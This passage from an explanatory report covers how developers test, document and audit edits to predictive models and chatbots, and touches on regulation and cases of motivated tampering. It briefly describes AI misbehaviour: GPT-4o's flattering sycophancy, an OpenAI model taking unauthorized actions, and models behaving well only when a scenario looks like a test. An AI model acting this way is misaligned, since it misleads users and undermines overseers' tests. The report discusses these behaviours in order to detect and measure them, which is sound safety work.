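If testers' warnings prove right one time in five, holding back a release is justified only when the potential harm is more than five times the lost benefit. Staff can better estimate how often warnings prove right by recording past objections, including those that managers overruled, and checking which ones came true. Delaying HH by two weeks would have deprived ChatGPT's users of little, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

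The harm also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, as writing, "This one can't be deprecated". A company can replace a chatbot on its own servers within a day, but doing so becomes harder once people are attached to it, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o.

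### The objection that vetoes reward staff taste

Giving testers this power could let a few employees impose their taste on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI acknowledges that its vibe checks involve "judgment and taste". More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement, To Vima reports, and one man said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Testers at one company may also share blind spots. The Model Behavior team that objected to HH had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. Experts can also disagree with one another. The German doctors who reviewed curves from a risk model agreed on which to keep no more often than chance.

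Waiting for rigorous numbers can also be harmful. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems. The safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea wasn't adopted until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A reminder to take a break takes little effort to add and is easy to remove, so it needed less evidence than withdrawing a model would.

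Developers can reduce the role of taste by turning a repeated impression into a test. They could show ten testers unlabeled answers from the old and new versions and ask which flatters more. If the versions were equally flattering, nine or more testers would pick the new one only about 1% of the time. The developers would then work out what the testers noticed. When a user asked the April version of GPT-4o about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". A developer could write 200 business plans as bad as that one, present each as the user's own and as a stranger's, and score every later version by how often it praises a plan only when it is the user's. OpenAI could have had such a test in April 2025, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

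OpenAI later followed a similar process with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company. Staff saw it take unauthorized actions that the existing tests had missed. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI halted access, added tests based on the failures, and then restored limited use.

A new test covers only the faults that people have already noticed, and it becomes less informative if developers train the model on similar examples, as Anthropic found with its blackmail scenarios. Testers therefore still need to spend time with each new version. Because formal tests often miss the subtler parts of a model's character, Anthropic published an "Impressions" section for the first time with Mythos Preview, containing striking outputs that its staff had collected. If staff keep noticing the same trait in such outputs, they can design the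 next test to measure it.

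## Testing an edited model when its score is expected to fall

A developer who deletes the asthma term from the pneumonia model expects a lower score on the hospital's old records, because the asthmatics in those records received special care. The lower score is therefore no reason to reject the edit, but it doesn't justify accepting it either, since a mistaken theory or a typing error would also lower the score. The developer needs tests that distinguish good edits from bad ones, and some of them require evidence from outside the original data.

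### Writing down the result beforehand

Even misleading records can show whether an edit does what its editor intended. In the invented hospital described earlier, 5% of 1,000 asthmatics die and 10% of 9,000 other patients die. The developer could write down these predictions before testing the edited model on a fresh sample of the same size:

| | Asthmatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death | Rises from 5% to 10% | No change |
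| Brier score | Rises by 0.001 to 0.004 | No change |
| Sent home, with an 8% cutoff | Falls from 1,000 to none | No change |

The range for the Brier score comes from a short calculation. If a share q of the asthmatics die, raising their predicted risk from 5% to 10% changes their average squared error by

0.0075 − 0.1q.

With q at 5%, this is a rise of 0.0025, and chance variation among 1,000 patients accounts for the rest of the range. If 7.5% of the new asthmatics die, the score stays the same, and if more die, it improves. Either result would suggest that the asthma pattern was partly due to chance in the first sample or that treatment had changed, and the editor would have to reconsider the explanation. Any change for the other patients would point to a programming mistake, because the terms of an additive model are separate.

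Vallon and colleagues list three kinds of stress test that help here: comparing subgroups, testing on a different population, and varying one input at a time to see how the prediction changes.

US makers of medical software have a regulatory reason to plan this way. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) invites them to describe future changes, how they will validate them and their likely impact when they first apply to sell a product. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, but a change that misses the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If a plan's only criterion were that the AUC must not fall, the company could not make the asthma edit under it. A company that expects to overrule a real pattern should therefore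 state in the plan how far the score may fall for the affected group.

### Why the total score hardly moves

The affected group needs its own score because a harmful edit, such as making the invented model predict a 0% risk for asthmatics, can lower the total score by as little as a good edit does.

| | Unedited | Term deleted | Harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for asthmatics | 5% | 10% | 0% |
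| Brier score, asthmatics | 0.0475 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Brier score, all 10,000 patients | 0.08575 | 0.08600 | 0.08600 |
| AUC, all 10,000 patients | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| Where asthmatics go | Home | Intensive care | Home |

The two edits have the same Brier score, but the harmful one has the better AUC because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Only the direction of the change and its effect on admissions show which edit is harmful.

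A simple inequality limits how much an edit to a rare group can change the total. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that two models make the same error on any case where they make the same prediction. It follows that

change in average error ≤ B × ρ,

where ρ is the share of cases on which the models disagree and B is the largest possible error on one case. The pneumonia model's age edit affected 28 of 5,000 patients, so it could not have changed accuracy by more than 0.56 percentage points, even if it had been wrong about all 28. The rule holds for accuracy and the Brier score but not for AUC, which depends on pairs of patients.

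The inequality also saves work, because reviewers need to check outcomes only where the models disagree. In Balachandran's experiments, updates that needed this check took a median of 327 labeled cases, compared with 2,906 under random labeling. Wang and colleagues' editing program, GAM Changer, can show the score for all patients, for those in the edited part of a curve, or for a category such as women.

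### A limit on the loss

When a developer retrains a model under a constraint instead of deleting one term, predictions shift a little for every patient. Patients without asthma will mostly get the same care as before, so their old outcomes are a fair guide. For these patients, the developer can set the largest acceptable drop in score and run a non-inferiority test. Drug researchers use this test to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than an agreed margin.

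Suppose a hospital will accept at most one extra misclassification per 100 patients without asthma, and has records of 4,000 such patients that were not used to build either model. A paired bootstrap, the method Koklev used to compare credit models, would work as follows.

1. Give each patient +1 if only the edited model classified them correctly, −1 if only the old model did, and 0 if the models agree.
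2. Average these numbers. Say the models disagree on 120 patients, and the edited one is right about 54 of them and the old one about 66. The average is −12/4,000, a loss of 0.3 percentage points.
3. Draw 4,000 patients at random from the same 4,000, allowing repeats, and take the average again. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and find the 500th lowest, which here is about −0.75 points.
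5. Accept the edit if that figure is above the limit of −1 point. This one passes.

If a missed death is 30 times worse than a false alarm, the developer can score patients who died at plus or minus 30 and run the same test, with a limit in the same units.

With 400 patients and 12 disagreements, split five to seven, the loss would be 0.5 points and the lower bound about −1.9. The edit would fail, although the data would not show that it did harm. Many developers would release it anyway because the loss is not statistically significant, but that rule becomes easier to pass as the data get worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows the danger by simulating an update that went slightly over the permitted loss in one of 32 groups, with 512 test cases in each. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm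 let it through in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test did so in 2.6%.

Zhang and colleagues keep the old model whenever the updated one fails the test. This makes sense for a routine update but not for the asthma edit, because the old model is the one suspected of being dangerous. If the edited model fails, doctors should decide the asthma cases without either model until the developer has more data or a better edit.

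Small permitted losses also add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies "bio-creep", the slow decline of a medical product through a series of changes that are each acceptable on their own. Ten edits that each lose up to one point could together lose ten. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new version with both the original model and the version before it.

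### Data the editor has not seen

GAM Changer recalculates the score after every edit. This helps the editor catch mistakes, but it also lets the editor try many small changes and keep those that happen to score well on the patients shown. Zhang and colleagues simulated such a search with 100 versions of a model, all slightly worse than the limit allowed. Testing each version separately and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Making the test stricter to account for the 100 attempts reduced this to 3.0%.

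*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured the same problem on real data. The study accepted every update that improved a model's validation score, then checked each one on data set aside from the start. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates, depending on the collection of data sets, brought no improvement. Of those that had raised the validation score by half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% brought none. Choosing updates on one set of data and judging them on another, and requiring a clear gain, cut the overall rate to at most 1.7%.

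That gate would reject the asthma edit because it requires the score to rise. A developer can drop that requirement and still keep the editing and testing data separate. The editor works with one set of patients, and a colleague holds a second set and tests the finished edit on it once. If fresh patients are scarce, the colleague can reuse the second set with a correction for repeated testing. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) tried such a procedure on 15 successive versions of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, using the same 500 intensive-care admissions each time.

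### What 28 patients can show

Separate scores for a rare group may be too uncertain to use. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 28 patients affected by the age edit died. Suppose none did. If each had a risk p of dying, the chance of seeing no deaths would be (1 − p)^28. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/28) = 10.1%,

so the data would be compatible with any risk up to about 10%. In the full data set about 11% of patients died, which means that a perfect survival record would barely distinguish these very old patients from the average one. A quick approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 10.7% here. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it works for subgroups too. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 patients without a single death.

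*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. A patient who died after going home might be missing from the hospital's records.

Non-inferiority tests have the same problem with small groups. Zhang and colleagues tried their test on a program that reads handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test images of each digit and a permitted loss of three percentage points. The test rejected every new version, including some that were more accurate on average than the old program. A developer who wants to edit predictions for a group this small has to pool records from many hospitals or acknowledge that the edit rests on judgement.

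### Reversing the rule

Koklev and Vallon and colleagues reversed their constraints to check that the original directions agreed with the data. This check does not suit the asthma edit, which deliberately goes against the data. In the invented hospital, a rule that asthma may not lower predicted risk would worsen the asthmatics' Brier score about as much as deleting the term. The reversed rule, that asthma may not raise predicted risk, would leave the score unchanged because the unedited model already satisfies it. A developer who relied on this check would therefore reject the edit, even though it saves 150 lives.

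The check is still useful if the developer predicts the right result, which depends on the reason for the edit. The reversed rule should score worse if it came from noise, or tie if the data are thin, but it should score better if the edit overrules a real pattern. If an editor claims to be overruling a real pattern and the reversed rule doesn't score better on fresh records, there may be no pattern for special treatment to explain. The check cannot justify the edit, though, because overruling a real pattern produces the same result whether doing so is wise or foolish.

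### Evidence from outside the original data

The asthma edit depends on a claim about asthmatics with pneumonia who stayed at home, and the records contain no such patients. A randomized trial would test the claim most directly. The pneumonia researchers ruled one out as unethical, but a trial could include only borderline patients about whom doctors disagree. Wang and colleagues report no trial of their edited pneumonia model.

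Chance or geography can sometimes partly replace random assignment. Doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so a simple comparison makes intensive care look deadly. According to Respiratory Therapy, Thomas Valley and colleagues studied 1,112,394 Americans over 64 hospitalized with pneumonia, comparing those who lived relatively close to a hospital that used intensive care heavily with those who lived farther away. Where people live should have little to do with how ill they are when they arrive. For patients whose treatment depended on distance, MDedge's *ICU care improves survival without raising costs* gives 30-day death rates of 14.8% in intensive care and 20.5% on ordinary wards. A randomized trial would need about 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

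This supports the doctors' belief that intensive care can hide the danger of pneumonia, but it compares intensive care with a ward, while the edited model decides between hospital and home. *Does the Marginal Hospitalization Save Lives?* (Currie and Slusky, 2020) studied that second decision among people aged 66 to 70 who came to emergency departments in New York State with respiratory conditions, including pneumonia and asthma. Before any adjustment, admitted patients were about three percentage points more likely to die within a year than those not admitted. The study then used the wide differences between hospitals in how readily they admit similar patients. For people of middling severity, the chance of admission ranged from 20% to 80%. Patients admitted because their nearest large hospital admitted more readily spent seven more days in hospital and had about $42,000 more in charges,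 but admission had no effect on deaths.

That result is a reason to doubt the asthma edit. If it holds for asthmatics, admitting more borderline patients would fill beds without saving lives. But it covers many respiratory conditions together, and it describes patients whom hospitals disagree about admitting. The asthmatics in the pneumonia records went straight to intensive care, so sending them home would be a much bigger change in treatment.

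Developers can also look for places that treat the same illness differently. In Japan, some hospital districts have no intensive care unit. *Critical care access and outcomes in residents of inpatient-care catchment areas* found that, after adjustment for other differences, critically ill residents of those districts were 11.1 percentage points less likely to enter intensive care and 0.96 points more likely to die in hospital. Before adjustment, their death rate was lower, at 22.7% against 23.3%, so the conclusion depends on the adjustment being correct. If the remaining difference in deaths were due only to intensive care admission, the figures would imply about nine deaths prevented per 100 extra admissions. For asthma, developers could look for hospitals that treat asthmatics with pneumonia the same way as other pneumonia patients.

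Statistical methods can estimate the risk of going without a treatment from ordinary records if some similar patients didn't receive it. *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients* compared pneumonia patients on ventilators in the two types of unit in Japan. Matching patients on their recorded characteristics gave a death rate 7.2 percentage points lower in intensive care, and an analysis based on distance gave a difference of 10.1 points. Both estimates point the same way, but the size of the difference varies with the method.

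*Prediction under interventions* (2023) applies this approach to testing a model by estimating how well it would predict outcomes if everyone, or nobody, received a treatment. A common way to do this is to give extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If only one in five asthmatics of a certain kind stayed on an ordinary ward, each one who did counts five times. The method fails if no comparable patient received the treatment, as with home treatment in the pneumonia records.

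### Running the model beside clinicians

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about new patients while the clinicians treating them cannot see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a six-month silent trial, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Hospitals run silent trials in different ways, and *Clinical AI Beyond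 Development*, a review of the field, cites work that found no formal guidance.

A silent trial of the asthma edit would show how many more patients the edited model would admit, and doctors could review the cases where the two versions disagree. The trial could not show whether the edit saves lives, because asthmatics would still get their usual care. For the same reason, the unedited model would keep scoring better.

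Once doctors act on the model, the hospital can study its effect on patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside medical records, argues that this effect, rather than a new accuracy curve, is the ultimate test. It suggests comparing patients just above and just below the cutoff at which the model flags them. With a cutoff of 8%, two patients with predicted risks of 7.9% and 8.1% are almost equally ill, but the model flags only the patient at 8.1%. If the flagged patients do clearly better, the flag probably helped. Few edits have evidence of this kind. The correction of kidney-transplant waiting times is an exception, because a national registry recorded who received a transplant before and after the change.

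### Language models

A safety edit to a chatbot should change its answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. Developers can test both with paired prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program and one about killing a neighbor. The model passes a pair only if it answers the harmless question and refuses the harmful one. A model that refuses everything passes no pairs, even though it gets a perfect score on the harmful questions.

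The developer can then set a loss limit for the harmless half. Suppose the limit is a rise in over-refusal of two percentage points on 500 harmless prompts. The old model refuses 10 of them. The edited model refuses eight that the old one answered and answers two that the old one refused, so it refuses 16 in total. The rise is only 1.2 points, but the upper bound from a paired test is about 2.2. That exceeds the limit, so the edit fails, and the developer needs more prompts or a better edit. Because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, the developer should ask each one several times and average the results for that prompt. The bootstrap should then resample whole prompts, since resampling single answers would treat ten answers to one prompt as independent evidence.

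People who have not seen the training data should write the final test, and some of it should cover different kinds of harm, to avoid the misleading improvement that Anthropic saw with its blackmail scenarios. As with the 28 pneumonia patients, the sample size limits what a clean result can show. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 prompts, the true rate for similar prompts could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers per million prompts.

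A language model may also behave well only when a situation looks like a test. To check, developers can write two versions of each scenario, one obviously artificial and one that closely imitates real use, and give both to the model before and after the edit. Suppose there are 300 scenarios, and the old model misbehaves in 12 of each version, while the edited model misbehaves in 1 artificial version and 9 realistic ones. If realism made no difference, nine or more of the ten failures would fall in the realistic versions only about 1% of the time. The edit would have improved the test result far more than the model's likely behavior with users.

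Developers can search a reasoning model's written reasoning for remarks that a scenario looks staged, though a model might recognize a test without noting it there. They can also run the edited model on real requests, with users' permission, and have reviewers read its answers while users still get the old model's. Real requests contain fewer clues that they are tests, but serious misuse is rare among them, so developers still need the artificial scenarios.

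## Recording and auditing an edit

The team should record who asked for an edit, what that person stood to gain, and how many other versions the editor tried first, because test scores don't show these things and outsiders have no other way to learn them. The team should write the record while making the edit, because people who write down their reasons afterwards tend to choose ones that fit the result.

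### What the record should contain

A good record lets a stranger with the right training repeat the edit, test it and argue against it. It should contain:

- both versions of the model, in a form that runs
- the pattern the editor removed, and how many people it affects
- the reason, the evidence for it, and whether the editor thinks the pattern is noise or real
- who asked for the edit, who made it, who approved it, and what each of them could gain
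- the alternatives the editor tried, including abandoned ones
- scores before and after, for the affected group as well as for everyone
- the finding that would lead the team to reverse the edit.

Readers can use the third item to judge whether to expect a lower score on new data. The team can also prove that nobody altered the files later by computing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one character does, and giving the hashes to an outsider on the day of the edit.

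### A record for the pneumonia age edit

In the pneumonia model, Wang and colleagues gave patients over 100 the same age score as slightly younger patients. Every entry in this record comes from their paper except the last, which is a suggestion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model before | Additive model with 46 features; AUC 0.853 on the 30% of 14,199 patients held out for testing |
| Model after | The same, with higher age scores above 100 |
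| Pattern removed | Predicted risk plunges after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger |
| Noise or real? | Undecided: perhaps a few unusual patients, perhaps "good genes" |
| Reason | A low score might deny care to very old people who need it |
| Evidence | Few patients of that age; no new data |
| Who asked | Physicians |
| Who made the edit | A machine-learning researcher, on a video call with a physician and two other researchers |
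| Who approved it | Nobody named, beyond the discussion on the call |
| Interests | The team was demonstrating its own editing program |
| Alternatives tried | None reported |
| Score, everyone | Accuracy down 0.0004 on 5,000 training patients; no held-out score after the edit |
| Score, affected group | 28 patients, with women overrepresented; two survivors newly classified as deaths |
| Reverse the edit if | 54 or fewer deaths occur among 450 patients over 100 who received ordinary care |

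The record shows that nobody outside the team approved the edit and that the paper reports no score for the edited model on new patients. The accuracy figures also show that the edit didn't correct the prediction for anyone who died. The number of correct predictions fell by two, and the two misclassified survivors account for the whole drop. The edit affected only 28 patients, so this is weak evidence against it, but a reviewer should know about it.

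The condition for reversing the edit comes from a short calculation. Suppose the original curve implies a 15% risk of death for a typical patient in their nineties and 11% for one over 100. If the true risk for the older group is also 15%, the chance of seeing 54 or fewer deaths among 450 of them is about 4%. If it is 11%, the chance is about three in four. The full data set probably includes about 80 patients over 100, judging from the 28 among the 5,000, so the team would need more than five times as many patients in that group. The new patients must have received ordinary care, because a low death rate under special care would be a reason to keep the edit.

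### GAM Changer's history panel

GAM Changer, the program the team used, creates part of this record automatically. Its history panel is modeled on Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each time a user accepts an edit, the program saves a "commit" containing a copy of the model, the time, an identifier and a message. The program drafts a message describing the edit, and the user can add the reason, according to *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team. Users can return to any saved version, and they must look at and confirm every edit before saving the final model with its history.

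One data scientist who tried the program said the history would help in writing documents for the company's auditors. Another ended each message with their own name, as their company does for changes to code. This is useful because the papers' description of a commit doesn't include who made it.

The panel can also leave out failed attempts, because the user can cancel a change before accepting it or discard it later. An editor could try 20 shapes for the age curve, keep the one that scores best, and save a history with only one entry. The program would have to log every attempt to prevent this.

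The required review catches accidental mistakes, but the person confirming the edits may be the one who made them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users could still add harmful bias or maliciously manipulate predictions despite the safeguards, and they call for research on how to audit and regulate model editing. A participant in their study raised a similar worry: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

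### What bank regulators expect

In 2011, US bank regulators published SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, independence to be objective, and standing in the organization to get changes made. The pneumonia video call probably wasn't independent enough, since everyone on it belonged to the team demonstrating the program.

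The guidance recommends documenting a model's main assumptions and "qualitative judgments", which would include an edit made on expert advice. It also recommends clear responsibilities where interests may conflict, such as between the people who build a model and those who check it. A bank that followed this advice would disclose an edit to its own reviewers and to any government examiner who asked to see the files. Borrowers would not be told about the edit, although the bank must still give them reasons if it refuses them credit.

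When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance suggests evaluating that judgement by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes. This comparison is a good check on an edit that removes noise, but it would count against removing the asthma term.

Bank staff can also overrule a model without editing it, for example by approving an applicant it rejected. The 2011 guidance advised banks to record the reasons for such overrides and track how the cases turned out, and it treated frequent overrides as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. The new guidance's sections on using, validating and monitoring models don't mention overrides. They mention "overlays", which are adjustments added to a model's output, as one possible response when a model stops performing as expected.

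Dropping the advice on overrides removes a useful source of evidence. If loan officers keep approving the same kind of applicant the model rejects, and those applicants repay, the bank has a good reason to edit the model. Defaults would suggest that the officers misjudge this group.

The law firm Davis Polk describes the new guidance as more "principles-based" than the old. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover edits to a bank's chatbot.

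### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medical software maker's plan for changing its product before the company makes any changes under it. The company then keeps records of the changes it makes under the plan, and FDA inspectors can examine those records. An edit made before the company first applies to sell the product is harder to detect because the application concerns the finished model. The agency might not learn that an earlier version scored higher unless the company mentioned it.

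Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what the maker of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, must include in its technical documentation. The list covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, accuracy for particular groups of people, dated and signed test reports, and changes made over the system's life. It also covers decisions about trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, so a company that gave up accuracy to meet one of them would have to record that decision.

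An edit made for another reason should still appear among the design choices or later changes, though a company might describe it too briefly for anyone to judge it. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the public has no right to see it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

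Since August 2, 2025, the EU has separately required companies that make general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, to document how they trained a model and why they made their main design choices. They must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. It should also include any safety edit that changed the training.

### State laws on the largest AI models

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage severe risks. These developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

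California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. That summary would probably cover a change that stopped a model from helping with nerve agents, but not one that made a chatbot more flattering, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in 2025, because the law concerns risks such as mass deaths. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

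Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a first for a US state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its published framework, they could approve a model without learning what its developers changed or which scores fell.

A US hospital that edits a risk model for its own doctors may fall outside all of these rules. Its edit would then become known only if the hospital chose to publish a record of it.

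### What an auditor needs to see

Recent reviews of Anthropic show how much an auditor's conclusions can depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The public version omits some material, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version.

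In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, even if every statement in it was true.

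A developer might publish ten cases in which an edited model behaves better and leave out three in which it behaves worse. An auditor should therefore be able to choose from all the cases in which the old and new models behave differently.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that none of their conclusions changed while the company checked the text. But a veto right makes published reviews less informative even if a company never uses it, because readers can't know whether the company blocked other reviews.

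The terms have since changed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also argued that evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess. In November, METR published two reports based on wider access. Anthropic could still redact confidential information from these reports, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

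METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Seeing the redacted evidence made METR's opinion better informed, but readers had to take more of that opinion on trust.

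METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Auditors also need to see earlier drafts. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report during this process, so METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions and recommended the review of the version it first received. An auditor who sees only the final record of an edit could miss that the editor replaced a weak reason with a better one after a critic objected.

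Even full access has limits. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's report does divide its argument into numbered claims, but several of them call an outcome "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to say what evidence would refute that. Edits are easier to audit because they can be much narrower. For example, an outsider can check whether a condition such as "Reverse this if 54 or fewer of 450 patients die" has been met.

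### What companies publish about lost scores

AI companies usually publish a system card or technical report with a major model. These documents contain many scores for the released model, but readers also need scores for the model without a given safety change to measure how much that change lowered them. Companies have published such comparisons in different forms.

In 2022, OpenAI disclosed the "alignment tax" on its InstructGPT models, meaning the benchmark performance they lost through alignment training. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after training on human feedback. The average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, but the probabilities the model assigned to its answers became much less reliable. The report doesn't show how safety training alone affected performance, because the training served several purposes and gains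 from one part could have hidden losses from another.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allows a cleaner comparison, because the two products use the same model and differ in their safeguards. But the reported refusal rate excludes requests that the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

OpenAI's 2025 report on ChatGPT's responses to people in distress gives figures only for the gain in safety.

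A more useful system card would give each score before safety training, after it, and for the finished product with its filters on. It would also count requests diverted to a weaker model separately from refusals. Developers test many versions during training, so they probably have most of these figures already. If they object that scores from before safety training would show competitors or criminals what the model can do, they could give those scores to an auditor, who could publish only how much each score fell.

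## Telling a justified edit from motivated tampering

An honest editor and a dishonest one can document their changes equally well. Both override the data and cite expert knowledge, and both may lose very little accuracy. Suppose a company that sells an asthma drug to hospitals paid a developer to delete the asthma term from the pneumonia model so that hospitals would admit more asthmatics. The model's predictions, Brier score and AUC would be exactly the same as if doctors had asked for the deletion to save lives.

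An editor's motive matters to the extent that outsiders have to take the edit on trust, but a bad motive doesn't make an edit wrong. The hospital's records can't show what would happen to asthmatics at home, so everyone else relies on the doctors' honesty. The motive matters much less when new data can settle the question, such as whether a few unusual patients caused a dip in a curve.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

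Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made medical records software that also showed doctors alerts with suggestions about a patient's care. According to the law firm Dorsey (2020), the company earned its money from drug advertising instead of selling the software. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes its conduct.

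Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked a major opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The money came from the opioid company's marketing department, which also helped design the alert. Both companies expected the alert to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion had promoted the deal as a good return on investment. Dorsey reports that the criminal charge describes the pain alerts as inconsistent with guidelines from the CDC, the US public health agency.

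The department also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen similar deals with drug companies, and that sponsors helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and sometimes drafted its wording. The company settled these claims without a finding of liability. If the claims are true, a doctor who asked for the source of an alert might have received a genuine guideline that a sponsor had picked because it would sell a drug.

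The pain alert was a rule added to a program, so nobody could have caught it by noticing a drop in a held-out score. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors requires an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before the company uses it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct.

### Moody's and the coding error

The credit rating agency Moody's was right to change its model, and the misconduct came afterwards. In 2006 Moody's built a model to rate constant proportion debt obligations, a new investment whose buyers earned high interest by, in effect, insuring companies' debts. In January 2007 an analyst in New York found a coding error in the model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) investigated and reported that the error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. It affected notes from eleven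 issuers, worth just under $1 billion.

Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but left the published ratings alone. In April the committee responsible voted not to lower them, partly to protect the company's reputation and partly to avoid confirming a competitor's criticism. Moody's own rules allowed the committee to consider only analytical factors. When the committee finally began downgrading the notes in January 2008, it cited market movements since the vote and didn't mention the error. The public learned of the error that May from the Financial Times. Moody's later dismissed three managers. The SEC did not pursue a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over decisions made in Europe.

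In a January 2007 e-mail, one committee member described a kind of tampering that would be very hard to detect. The member was inclined to "minimize ratings impact" by accepting parameters "within possible ranges", so that nobody would suspect a bug. A model often has several settings that experts would consider reasonable, so an editor can pick the most convenient one, defend it truthfully, and still hide the reason for the choice. The SEC does not say whether the committee did this.

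### Grok's instructions and Meta's ranking entry

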